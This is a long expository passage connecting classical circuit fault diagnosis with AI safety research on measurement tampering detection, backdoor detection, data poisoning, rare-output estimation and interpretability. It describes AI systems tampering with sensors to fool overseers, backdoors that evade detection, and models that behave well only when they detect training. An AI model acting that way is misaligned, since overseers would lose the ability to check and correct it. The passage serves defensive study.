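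The test was easier than the real problem in some ways. It left out cases where the diamond was safe but a measurement would have been positive even if the diamond were gone. The datasets were also fixed, so no AI was learning to avoid the detector. An AI that was learning to do so might produce few failed attempts at tampering for the probe to learn from. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could create examples of partial tampering, or train a copy of the AI to tamper in a safe environment.

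The probe could also raise a false alarm when someone other than the AI tampers with the sensors. Suppose a thief attacks the sensors, but the AI protects both the sensors and the diamond. The model may represent the attack and the possibility of mixed readings just as it would if the tampering had succeeded, so the probe could flag the case even though the diamond is safe and the sensors are accurate.

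### Learning two concepts that disagree

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) tests ACE, a method that doesn't need failed attempts. On trusted data, "the diamond is safe" and "all the sensors look normal" are always true together, so a classifier trained on that data could learn either one. ACE trains two classifiers at once. Both must be right on trusted data but disagree on some untrusted inputs. At each step, ACE finds the untrusted inputs they already disagree on most and trains them to disagree there more confidently.

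For the benchmark, Daniels and colleagues allowed disagreement in only one direction, where the sensors look normal but the diamond is missing. This also identifies the classifier that tracks the diamond, which should be the one that answers "no" in these cases. ACE uses the untrusted texts but not their measurements.

Daniels and colleagues ran ACE on the diamonds and the stories, averaging over eight runs. ACE came within 0.01 of the best AUROC on the diamonds and did much better than the simple baselines on the stories. The best method on both was probing for evidence of tampering, which scored 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories. Roger and colleagues had reported 0.95 and 0.86 for the same technique. Daniels and colleagues suspect that small differences in how the underlying models were trained caused the gap, and they caution against comparing the results directly.

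ACE requires an estimate of how often the two concepts imply different labels. Daniels and colleagues set a lower limit of 10%, and about 10% of the untrusted cases were fake positives. Christiano's ε is instead an upper limit on how often bad reasons occur in the trusted data. If tampering were much rarer than ACE's limit, the method would force the classifiers to disagree about cases where nothing was wrong. The classifiers might also learn to disagree based on an irrelevant feature, because any feature that separates the untrusted inputs would satisfy the training objective as long as both classifiers stayed accurate on the trusted data.

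All these methods rely on having several measurements of the outcome that are reliable when nobody tampers with them. A review of *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the post that accompanied Roger and colleagues' paper, objects that such measurements are impossible for most of the important tasks people will want AI to do. Roger and colleagues think they are possible for many tasks with concrete, short-term results. For example, an AI that runs a power plant might buy electricity instead of generating it, or hack the meters, and extra measurements could reveal this if the AI didn't tamper with them too. They accept that the approach wouldn't help with research whose value people can recognize only once the whole problem is solved.

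## Intermittent faults and rarely triggered behavior

GDE combines readings that a repairer takes at different times, which is valid only if the circuit's behavior doesn't change between them. Suppose M1 outputs 4 while the repairer reads F=10 and G=12, but outputs 6 a minute later when the repairer reads X. GDE would rule out M1 as the only fault and diagnose A1 as faulty, even though A1 has worked all along.

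This presumption still allows a broken part to be right some of the time. A broken M1 might multiply 3 by 2 correctly but 5 by 7 incorrectly, a steady fault that only some inputs expose. An *intermittent* fault comes and goes even when the inputs stay the same. A worn printer roller, for example, usually grips the paper but occasionally slips.

Olivier Raiman and colleagues call a component *non-intermittent* if its output depends only on its inputs. A program that assumes components are non-intermittent can rule out more diagnoses with a second test. Suppose the second test changes B to 1 and D to 5 and keeps the other inputs the same. F and G should now both be 11, and they are. A weak fault model alone rules nothing out here, because a broken component may still give the right output. But M1 received 3 and 2 in both tests. If it were the only broken component, it must have output 4 the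 first time and 6 the second, which a non-intermittent component can't do. {M2, M3} is ruled out too, because M3 would have output 8 and then 6 from the same inputs. Of the four minimal diagnoses, only {A1} and {M2, A2} remain.

### Why one good reading no longer clears a part

*Diagnosing Multiple Persistent and Intermittent Faults* (de Kleer, 2009) extends GDE to faults that come and go, which are among the most common and most difficult faults in cars and printers. In addition to its failure probability p(c), each component c has a probability g(c) of behaving correctly on a given occasion even though it is faulty. If a worn roller slips on one sheet in 100, its g is 0.99.

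Suppose exactly one component is faulty. After each reading, the program multiplies the probability that c is the faulty one by a factor:

- If c can affect the reading, the factor is g(c) for a correct value and 1 − g(c) for a wrong one.
- If c can't affect the reading, the factor is 1 for a correct value and 0 for a wrong one.

It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose someone has read only F=10, so that A1, M1 and M2 are equally likely suspects, and g is 0.9 for each. The next reading is X=6, the correct value. GDE would clear M1. In the new scheme, M1's probability is multiplied by 0.9, which lowers it from 0.333 to 0.300, while the other two stay at 0.333. After rescaling, M1 has 0.310 and the others have 0.345 each. More correct readings of X lower M1's probability gradually:

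| Correct readings of X | M1 | M2 | A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.310 | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| 5 | 0.228 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 10 | 0.148 | 0.426 | 0.426 |

De Kleer's example uses the same numbers for a circuit in which two logic gates feed a third. A single wrong reading of X would identify the faulty gate, because neither M2 nor A1 can affect X. But correct readings of X can't show whether M2 or A1 is faulty, so the repairer has to measure Y as well. If A1 is the faulty gate, the probability assigned to that fault passes 0.9 only after 55 correct readings, divided between X and Y.

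In larger circuits, intermittent faults similarly take more measurements to find than steady ones. On a benchmark circuit with 160 gates, the entropy rule needed an average of 5.5 measurements to find a steady fault and 94 to find an intermittent one. It still identified the wrong gate in 8% of the intermittent cases.

De Kleer gives steady faults their own modes, such as an output stuck at 0, and treats the unknown mode as intermittent. Setting g to 0 would not represent steady faults well in general, because it would mean that a broken part always gives a wrong output, which is a strong fault model.

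g is rarely known in advance. If only one part is faulty, the program can estimate g by counting how often that part has behaved correctly. A correct reading counts only if a malfunction in the part would have changed it.

### Estimating g when several parts are faulty

When several parts are faulty, it is unclear which of them caused a given failure, so simple counting no longer works. *Diagnosing Intermittent Faults Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Abreu and van Gemund, 2009) addresses this problem for software. The components are lines of code, and the observations are which lines each test ran and whether it passed.

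A test passes if every faulty line it ran behaves correctly. If the lines fail independently, the probability of a pass is the product of their g values, where g is the probability that a faulty line behaves correctly when it runs. For each candidate diagnosis, the program Barinel finds the g values that make the observed test results most probable. If the only faulty line ran in three passing tests and one failing test, the probability of those results is g³(1 − g), which is highest at g = 3/4.

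Now suppose a candidate diagnosis says that lines 1 and 2 are both faulty, and there are four tests:

| Faulty lines run | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fail | 1 − g₁ |
| 1 and 2 | Fail | 1 − g₁g₂ |
| 2 | Pass | g₂ |
| 1 | Pass | g₁ |

The product of these four probabilities is highest when g₁ is 1/3 and g₂ is 1. Line 1 can account for both failures, so the estimate attributes no mistakes to line 2. Barinel ranks the candidates by combining the highest probability for each one with its prior probability.

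Abreu and van Gemund tested Barinel on ten programs with known faults. They measured the share of each program that a developer following the ranking would inspect needlessly. For one text-processing program with five faults, this was 6.6% with Barinel and 30.8% with a model that assumes steady faults. Barinel did best in 26 of 30 comparisons. The steady-fault model did better on a scheduling program with five faults, with 28.9% against Barinel's 34.9%. Nearly every failing test of that program ran all the faulty lines, so they acted like a single fault.

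Most software is deterministic, but its faults look intermittent here because the model records which lines ran and not the values those lines handled. De Kleer gives a similar example from hardware. If two wires touch, a gate may seem to fail at random, but a more detailed model that included the contact would explain every failure.

### Backdoors as steady faults

A backdoor can look intermittent for the same reason to someone who knows only that the network usually behaves well and occasionally doesn't. The weights of a trained network are fixed, so it computes the same output each time it gets the same input. (A language model may answer one prompt in several ways because a separate step picks each word at random, but the network's probabilities for the next word don't change.) Unlike the worn roller, then, a backdoor is a steady fault that only inputs with the trigger expose.

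This affects how much we can learn from testing. Each sheet that feeds correctly through a printer is some evidence that the roller isn't worn, because a worn roller could have slipped on that sheet. A backdoored network behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, so a test is informative only to the extent that its input might contain the trigger.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a network has a backdoor, and the trigger would appear in one of every trillion ordinary inputs. After a billion tests without any misbehavior, the chance of a backdoor falls only to 0.999%. An attacker who knows the trigger can use it at any time.

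### Inspecting a network or checking an input

Someone who examines a network before anyone uses it has to decide whether any possible input would activate a backdoor, while someone who monitors the network as it runs only has to decide whether the current input does. Monitoring should be easier, because an attacker has to present the trigger to use the backdoor, and the monitor can then observe both the trigger and the calculation it sets off.

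In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that it is possible to plant backdoors that no efficient algorithm can detect before the trigger appears. For some simple networks, this is true even if the defender can read every weight.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) removes the restriction to efficient algorithms. In its construction, the weights of backdoored and honest networks have nearly the same probability distribution, so even unlimited computing time would hardly help to tell them apart. The result covers deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random compression of the input and whose later layers roughly preserve distances. The backdoor is unusual because it hides a difference between inputs instead of switching on a new behavior. The network's creator can make a secret change to any input that leaves the output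 almost the same.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study detection at runtime as a game. The players agree on a class of functions that output 0 or 1, and the game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses an original function from the class and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
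3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the class. It must give a different output from the original on the trigger, but may differ on at most a small fraction r of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

(The paper calls the fraction ε, but it has nothing to do with the ε in Christiano's rule for sub-explanations.)

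The order of the steps matters. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on a single special input and 0 on all others. If the attacker could see the trigger before choosing the original function, they could make the trigger its special input and give the backdoored function a different special input at random. Whether the defender was given the original or the backdoored function, they would then see a function with a random special input, plus another random input on which it outputs 0, so no defender could do better than guess.

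The class's *VC dimension*, a measure of its flexibility, is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. Christiano and colleagues prove that, with unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every time if and only if r is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

The defender relearns the function from ordinary inputs. For each of many small samples, they run the function they were given, learn a new function from the results, and use it to predict the output on the suspicious input. They flag the input if most predictions disagree with the given function's output. The samples are small enough that most contain no input on which the backdoored function differs from the original. But if the class of functions is very flexible, the attacker can change the output on one input in a way that can't be detected from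 the outputs on other inputs.

This strategy can take exponential time. A similar strategy is efficient for classes that an efficient algorithm can learn. Some other classes can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently, at least if the functions can consult a shared source of random bits.

For logic circuits of realistic size, no efficient defense exists under standard cryptographic assumptions. One of these is that *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible, which means scrambling circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two circuits with the same behavior. The attacker can use it to hide a special case for the trigger, so that even a defender who has the trigger and the complete circuit can barely do better than guessing.

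Runtime detection can therefore fail too. Christiano and colleagues think that ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, though a trained network might be obscure in a looser sense. They also point out that a defender who had the secret key used to build the circuit would win easily. By analogy, a record of how a network was trained might make its backdoors detectable.

### A defense that looks at the path

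One of their defenses doesn't involve learning. A decision tree tests one bit of the input at a time. Each result determines which bit to test next, until the path ends at an output. If all inputs are equally likely, an input has a 1 in 2^k chance of following a particular path with k tests.

Suppose the trigger's path has j tests in the original tree and k in the backdoored one. Each tree gives the same output for the trigger and any input that matches it on every bit tested on either path, so the trees disagree on that input too. At least one input in 2^(j+k) matches. If the trees may disagree on at most one input in 2^60, then j + k must be at least 60, so at least one of the paths must have 30 or more tests.

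In an original tree with 1,000 endpoints, a random input has a path of 30 tests or more with probability at most 1,000/2^30, or about one in a million. The trigger is random with respect to the original tree, so the long path is almost certainly in the backdoored tree. A defender who flags every input with a path that long will therefore be wrong at most about once in a million games.

Christiano and colleagues call this kind of defense *mechanistic*. Like mechanistic anomaly detection, it checks whether the output on a given input came about in the usual way, and it needs no examples of backdoors. They have few other examples of such defenses. For logical formulas, flagging any input that gives some gate an unusual combination of values can miss a backdoor. Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor in which every combination at every gate occurs on at least one-eighth of random inputs.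 The backdoor becomes visible only after someone rewrites the formula in an equivalent form.

This work is motivated by the possibility that an AI system will cooperate only while it sees signs that it is in training. The analogy is imperfect, because such a system's misbehavior wouldn't have to work for a randomly chosen trigger. Christiano and colleagues find defenses based on relearning unsatisfying here, since a similar learning process would have caused the problem.

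Other researchers have studied the problem under different rules. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) fixes the input distribution but lets the attacker choose particular inputs, so its results aren't directly comparable. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser and colleagues try to remove the effect of a backdoor without detecting it. They show that this can't be more efficient than training a clean model from scratch unless the method makes assumptions about the input distribution.

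*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) considers a defender who has examples of the trigger. It separates the question of whether a defender can get representative examples from that of whether reconstructing the trigger from them is harder than planting it. Access to the weights doesn't guarantee such examples. In practice, they come from attempts to provoke misbehavior or from investigating an incident, and an attacker can make them scarce.

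### Estimating the probability of a rare output

A network's owner might also want to estimate how likely a harmful output is without identifying the inputs that cause it. The obvious method is to run the network on random inputs and count the harmful outputs. But if such an output occurs once in a billion inputs, a sample of 65,536 will almost certainly give an estimate of zero.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared other methods at the same budget of 65,536 runs. Wu and Hilton tried to estimate how often each of three small language models would choose a particular word or word fragment as its next output. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and they measured them with about 4.3 billion runs.

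One approach, *importance sampling*, draws inputs from a different distribution in which the rare output is more common, then corrects for the change. An input that is a million times as common in the new distribution counts a millionth as much. The other approach, *activation extrapolation*, estimates the probability from the network's activations on ordinary inputs. The best version splits each final activation into two parts and assumes they are independent. Combining every first part with every second part turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

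Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the rare output, and a good backdoor makes those inputs hard to find. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input. We can easily estimate the probability of a particular output if we treat the outputs as random, even though finding an input that produces it is infeasible. Activation extrapolation doesn't need to find a triggering input, but it could still miss a backdoor that doesn't show up in the activations on ordinary inputs.

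*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that, on the same models, importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest outputs as zero, while the independence method tended to overestimate it. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in a real application.

Parulekar and Liu propose a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, a one-in-100-million event could be split into eight steps, each with a probability of one in ten. The method starts with typical activations and moves them toward the rare output one step at a time. Its estimates were less biased than those of the independence method but more scattered. It did about as well or better when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, and worse when underestimates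 were penalized much more. Someone checking for a catastrophic output might therefore prefer the independence method, which tends to overestimate.

Wu and colleagues avoid sampling altogether, but so far only for networks with random weights.

### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Checking the training data may not reveal a backdoor either. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned examples with little effect on their own can create a backdoor once someone adds clean examples of the same kind.

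Researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it generate 5,000 lists of numbers. The lists contained no German, but each prompt included a trigger word. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists from the original model to the training data, with prompts that lacked the trigger, the trained copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained the trigger and never otherwise. Training for longer on the first 5,000 lists alone didn't have this effect.

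Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple statistical model. In the poisoned examples, the trigger always appears with the number task, so the data leave unclear which of them goes with the hidden trait, and the network mostly learns to associate the trait with the task. The clean examples contain the same task without the trait, which makes the trigger the better predictor. With constants chosen for illustration, the model predicts that the network will pick up about 3% of the trait from the poisoned examples alone and 76% after the clean ones are added.

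The effect also occurred with harmful behavior. A model was trained only on examples of cheating on tasks, each with an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. Under that instruction, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 15.7% when the cheating examples made up 20% of the training set and the rest were honest answers under an ordinary instruction. Under the ordinary instruction, the rate was 4.5%, close to the rate before training.

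Most of these experiments used two small language models, and the effect was weaker or absent when the clean data had little in common with the poisoned data. But the experiments show that the same examples can be nearly harmless in one training set and create a backdoor in another. Someone who screens data by training a separate model on each batch could approve every batch and still end up with a backdoored network.

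## Why a trained network has no given list of components

Consistency-based diagnosis starts with a finite list of components, a separate rule for how each one behaves, the connections between them, and a design that would work if every component did. A circuit's designers supply all of this, but nobody does for a trained network. Even circuits can fail in ways that the list leaves out.

### Two wires that touch

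A *bridge fault* is an accidental connection, such as a splash of solder that joins two pins on a chip. Reiter concedes that his theory doesn't cover these faults. It needs a list, fixed in advance, of the components that might fail, and a bridge isn't on that list because it isn't part of the design.

Davis gives the example of a six-bit adder with one slice for each binary digit. When it adds 21 and 19, it outputs 36 instead of 40. A single fault could explain this error if it is in the slice for the twos digit, in the slice for the fours digit, or on the wire that brings in the fours digit of the first number. In a second test, it adds 1 and 19 and outputs 4 instead of 20. The only single faults that could explain this error are in the slice for the sixteens digit or on the wire that brings in the sixteens digit of the second number, and neither of these could explain the first error.

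Davis's program then drops the assumption that the schematic shows every connection. In this type of circuit, if two wires touch, forming a bridge, a 0 on either one pulls both to 0. The program looks for two wires that each wrongly carried 0 in one test while the other correctly carried 0. It discards pairs that don't have neighboring pins on the circuit board. Two possible bridges remain, and two more tests identify the real one. This bridge joins the wire for the first number's fours digit to a wire inside the sixteens slice that should carry 1 when exactly one of the two numbers has a 1 in its sixteens digit.

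This one bridge explains both results. In the first test, 21 and 19 both contain a 16, so the wire in the sixteens slice carries 0. It pulls the fours digit of 21 down to 0, and the adder computes 17 + 19 = 36. In the second test, only 19 contains a 16, so the wire in the sixteens slice should carry 1. But the number 1 has no 4, so the fours wire carries 0 and pulls the sixteens wire down. The sum loses its 16 and comes out as 4.

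A program that allowed for several faults but not for bridges would still find diagnoses. It might report that the fours slice and the sixteens slice were both faulty, and a repairer would then replace two working parts.

Davis explains that bridges are hard to find because they join neighbors on the board that may be far apart in the schematic. Which components count as neighbors depends on how they affect one another, such as through wires, touching pins or heat. If a program considers every kind of interaction, any component could be at fault, but if it leaves one kind out, it can't find the faults which that kind causes. Davis therefore begins with the fewest kinds of interaction and allows more only when the results contradict each other. He proposes considering the failure of a single part first, then bridges, and errors in assembly and design last.

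De Kleer later found a way to include bridges from the start. An earlier proposal had added an imaginary insulator wherever two wires might touch, but the number of insulators grows with the square of the circuit's size. *Modeling when connections are the problem* instead treats each connection as a component that can work, be shorted to others, or fail in an unknown way. The model describes how strongly each part attached to a connection pulls the connection's voltage up or down, so the program can calculate what would happen if any two connections touched. In a circuit with six gates and one wrong output, only 9 of the 66 possible shorts between two connections explain the reading.

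### Three gates that pass every test

De Kleer's model covers faults in connections that someone thought to describe. Kuhn and de Kleer's *Diagnosis with Incomplete Models* considers interactions that nobody has described. It mentions the Mars Polar Lander, which was probably lost because deploying one of its legs caused a brief false signal in a touch sensor. The lander registered this as a touchdown and shut off its engines about 40 meters above the ground.

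Their example is a circuit with three gates in a row. Gates A and B are AND gates, which output 1 only if both inputs are 1, and C is an inverter. B receives the output of A and one outside input, and C receives the output of B. When all the outside inputs are 1, A and B should output 1, and C should output 0. The measured output of C is 1, so the minimal diagnoses are {A}, {B} and {C}.

A technician then tests each gate separately:

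| Test | Inputs | Output | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole circuit | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | No |
| A alone | 1, 1 | 1 | Yes |
| B alone | 1, 1 | 1 | Yes |
| C alone | 1 | 0 | Yes |

If each gate always gives the same output for the same inputs, the last three results imply that the whole circuit should output 0. This contradicts the first result, whichever gates we assume are broken. Reiter proved that a diagnosis exists exactly when the system description and the observations are consistent with each other. Here they are inconsistent, so there is no diagnosis.

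One possible explanation is that no component is faulty, but A and C both pass on their signals slowly. Each is fast enough to meet its specification, and the final output is wrong only because the two delays add up.

Kuhn and de Kleer extend the abnormality assumption from single components to groups, so the description can state that the interaction between A and C is abnormal even though A and C are both normal. They also record which components could have affected each observation. The reading from the whole circuit involves all three gates, so an abnormal interaction among any of them could explain it. The tests of single gates involve no interactions, so they still show that each gate is normal. The simplest remaining diagnoses are an abnormal interaction between A and B, A and C, or B and C.

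This method doesn't require knowing which components are close together. Böttcher (1995) had generalized Davis's approach to other kinds of neighbors in *No Faults in Structure?*, but according to Kuhn and de Kleer it still needed that information. Their own method has to allow for many more possible interactions. Three components have only four, but 100 have about 10^30, so their program considers an interaction only when necessary. The method still starts with a list of gates that someone can remove and test one at a time.

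### When only the explanation can be wrong

Explaining a trained network is theory formation. Suppose we explain a neuron as responding to dogs, and it also responds to a picture of a mop. The explanation is wrong or incomplete, but the neuron isn't broken, because the network's weights determine every activation.

Mechanistic anomaly detection begins as theory formation. While researchers are looking for the normal explanation π, they treat any mismatch with the trusted data as a reason to revise π. Once they use π to check new inputs, they presume it is right, as a repairer presumes the schematic is right, so a mismatch becomes a reason to flag the input.

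A repairer has better grounds for trusting a schematic than a detector has for relying on the explanation π. Engineers drew the schematic before anyone built the device, and other copies of the device may have worked for years. The evidence for π is that it fits the trusted data, but an explanation can fit that data and still misdescribe the mechanism. For example, suppose a network's output rises with the size of an object along a gentle curve. A straight line might fit almost perfectly over the range of sizes in the trusted data. If π uses the straight line, a much larger object will produce a mismatch even though the network's mechanism hasn't changed. The mismatch alone doesn't show whether the network has done something new or π was wrong all along.

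Kuhn and de Kleer's circuit raises the same problem for a repairer. Once every gate has passed its test, the sensible conclusion is that the model of the circuit is incomplete. But reaching that conclusion requires testing the gates separately, and so knowing where one gate ends and the next begins.

### What a component would have to be

The components of the multiplier-adder circuit have three properties that make them useful for diagnosis:

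- *Separate behavior.* The rule for M1 describes what M1 does without mentioning any other component.
- *Stable boundaries.* M1 is the same part whatever the inputs are and whoever examines the circuit.
- *Complete coverage.* The five components and their connections account for every output.

Researchers have proposed several kinds of unit for neural networks, and none of them clearly has all three:

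| Unit | Separate behavior | Stable boundaries | Complete coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Often | Yes | Only some layers |
| Learned feature | Often | Depend on how it was learned | Approximate |
| Attention head | Sometimes | Yes | Only some layers |
| Circuit | Yes, if someone can isolate it | No agreed definition | Only the behavior studied |
| Term of a heuristic argument | A contribution, not a behavior | Depend on the argument | Approximate |

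Most of the evidence comes from language models. For each word or word fragment, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*, and each layer adds to it in turn. Attention layers add information from other words. The MLP layers between them consist of neurons. Each neuron calculates one number, its activation, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to the residual stream.

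### Are single neurons clean enough?

A network's architecture lists its neurons, which makes them the obvious candidates for components, but Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neuron. If that were true, each neuron on the list would contain parts of many different components.

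Research published in late 2026 suggests that neurons are cleaner than this. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's October essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers had misread the standard examples of superposition. It treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood.

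Many jobs that look unrelated are connected. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on the cutoff below which activations are ignored and on what counts as one job.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion at Anthropic by examining both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that a neuron's contribution keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's behavior depends on about as few neurons as learned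 features, previously the main alternative.

These results improve the case for separate behavior, but a neuron with a single function can still be hard to describe. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds the name "John" to a model's predictions, both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. An automated description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention "John". If π described the neuron by the topics that activate it, and the trusted data included only computer security, an innocent question about the Bible would look like an anomaly. A description based on what the neuron contributes would avoid this false alarm.

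Facts also don't correspond to single neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented related concepts. A circuit component can be the only one that performs its function, so breaking it causes a symptom. If many neurons share a function, an anomaly may be a small change in each of them.

The number of neurons involved may grow with the model. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, found that neurons are sparse, meaning that only a small share matter for any one word. In the model tested, switching off all but the strongest 7.8% of the relevant neurons raised prediction error by only 2.9%.

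inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models of different sizes. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that the model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number it had to keep was about 20 times as high. An explanation of a single prediction would therefore have to mention far more neurons, even if each one were easy to understand.

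The allowed rise in error is also an average over many words. If a group of neurons matters only when a rare trigger appears, switching it off would hardly change the average, so this test could class it as unimportant. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) replies to Goodfire that how hard a network is to interpret depends on the dataset, and that interpretability is supposed to help with unexpected behavior in new situations. This is a serious objection for anomaly detection, because the inputs that matter most may be unlike any that researchers used to describe the neurons.

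### Features, attention heads and circuits

Researchers get *learned features* by training a second network to imitate part of the first. One common type of second network, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. Another type, the transcoder, imitates a layer's calculation instead of just its activations.

nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, uses transcoders to replace both the MLP layers and the attention layers of GPT-2, an early language model. This comes closer than neurons do to covering the whole network. But the replacement only approximates the original, and a detector that monitors it could miss whatever the approximation leaves out. If the second network learned from ordinary text, it might have no feature for a backdoor's trigger.

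The boundaries of learned features also depend on choices made in training. A short list with one feature for cars and a longer list with separate features for sports cars and trucks could both describe the same network accurately. A feature may also not be a single quantity. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes a vision model that represents a rabbit with several numbers, so that the ears and the face have different positions. Balsam expects researchers to need one method for the residual stream, another for MLP layers and a third for attention.

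An attention layer is made up of *attention heads*, each of which determines how much a word should draw on each of the other words and what information to bring over. The architecture sets their boundaries, as it does for neurons, but a head can bring over different kinds of information in different sentences. For this reason, nuppal's method splits each head's computation into features, with typically 10 to 20 active for each word when the head determines how much the word should draw on each of the others.

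In research on neural networks, a *circuit* is a group of units that together perform a task. Circuits would be the closest match to a device's components, because each would have a function. Arora and colleagues developed a way to trace circuits through neurons without first training a second network to supply features. But tracing the neurons that contribute to one behavior doesn't determine which of them form a component, since the same neurons may also contribute to other behaviors.

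*Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) starts from the idea that training selects some circuits and eliminates others, as evolution does with organisms. Its predictions differ greatly depending on what counts as a circuit, and the obvious definitions seem inconsistent. The essay concludes that defining a circuit, which had looked like a detail, is the main problem.

Some researchers have moved away from the search for a complete list. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on decomposing networks into understandable components, but now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models for misaligned reasoning that they don't write down. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency, so the change isn't evidence that a complete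 decomposition is impossible.

### Choosing terms from a fixed sum

Mechanistic anomaly detection can work with components that make no sense to people, but Christiano's ε rule needs a fixed set of mechanisms, because otherwise it would flag nearly everything.

In the vault example, the reason "nobody tries to steal the diamond" has a probability of 0.6, so the rule can't drop it when ε is 0.01. But if someone splits it into 100 equally likely reasons by time of day, each has a probability of only 0.006, and the rule can drop any one of them. If the new input falls between 9:00 and 9:14, the rule can drop "nobody tries to steal the diamond between 9:00 and 9:14". The remaining reasons don't explain the input, so the rule flags it. The same would happen at any other time of day.

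To prevent this, the sub-explanations must come from a sum whose terms are fixed before the new input arrives. Suppose a network scores each photograph for how likely it is to show a cow. On trusted photographs of cows, the score averages 10, and π divides it into contributions from the animal's shape, its texture and the background. With ε at 0.01, a sub-explanation can leave out terms that contribute up to 0.1 on average, so it can drop only the background.

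| Photograph | Shape | Texture | Background | Score | Share explained without background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trusted photograph | 6 | 3.95 | 0.05 | 10 | 99.5% |
| Ordinary new photograph | 6.2 | 3.7 | 0.1 | 10 | 99% |
| Unclear animal in a pasture | 1 | 1 | 8 | 10 | 20% |

The rule passes the ordinary photograph and flags the unclear one. It would flag the ordinary photograph only if it allowed a sub-explanation such as "shape and texture, except in this photograph", which explains almost all of the trusted data and none of the new score. A fixed sum doesn't allow this exception, because dropping the shape term removes it for every photograph and loses 60% of the average score.

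But the same total can be written as different sums, all mathematically correct. The shape term might be the sum of 100 smaller terms, one for each of 100 edge detectors, with an average contribution of 0.06. The rule could then drop any one of them. Suppose a photograph shows a cow standing behind a wall, and the network recognizes the cow almost entirely from the outline of one horn. The photograph passes if shape is a single term, but if shape is split into 100 edge terms, the rule can drop the one for the horn and flag the photograph.

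Device diagnosis depends less on how finely the components are divided. If someone describes M1 as 50 logic gates instead of one multiplier, the diagnoses will list gates, but F will still be 10 instead of 12, and the circuit will still be faulty. Under the ε rule, dividing a mechanism more finely can change which inputs count as anomalies.

A heuristic argument such as covariance propagation could supply the terms without using any particular new input. That would prevent anyone from choosing the terms to suit a case, but it wouldn't show that the terms were the right size. ARC regards limiting the number of sub-explanations as one of several unsolved problems, any of which could make the approach fail.

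A program must also be able to recognize which mechanism produced an output. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* discusses this as a separate problem from finding an explanation.

### Diagnosis from connections alone

One could reply that diagnosis doesn't need a full description of each component. *Automatic Systems Diagnosis Without Behavioral Models* (Gupta, Abreu and colleagues) presents a method, ANTARES, that uses only a circuit's connections and whether each output is right or wrong. A project at ASML, a Dutch company that makes machines for producing computer chips, motivated the work. A diagnostic model there had cut the time needed to find some faults from days to minutes, and had taken only 25 working days to build. Managers ended the project when they learned that software could generate only 80% of such a model automatically.

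ANTARES assumes only that a working component with correct inputs gives a correct output. For each wrong output, it treats the set of components that could have affected that output as a conflict. It then finds the minimal hitting sets of these conflicts as usual and ranks them by probability.

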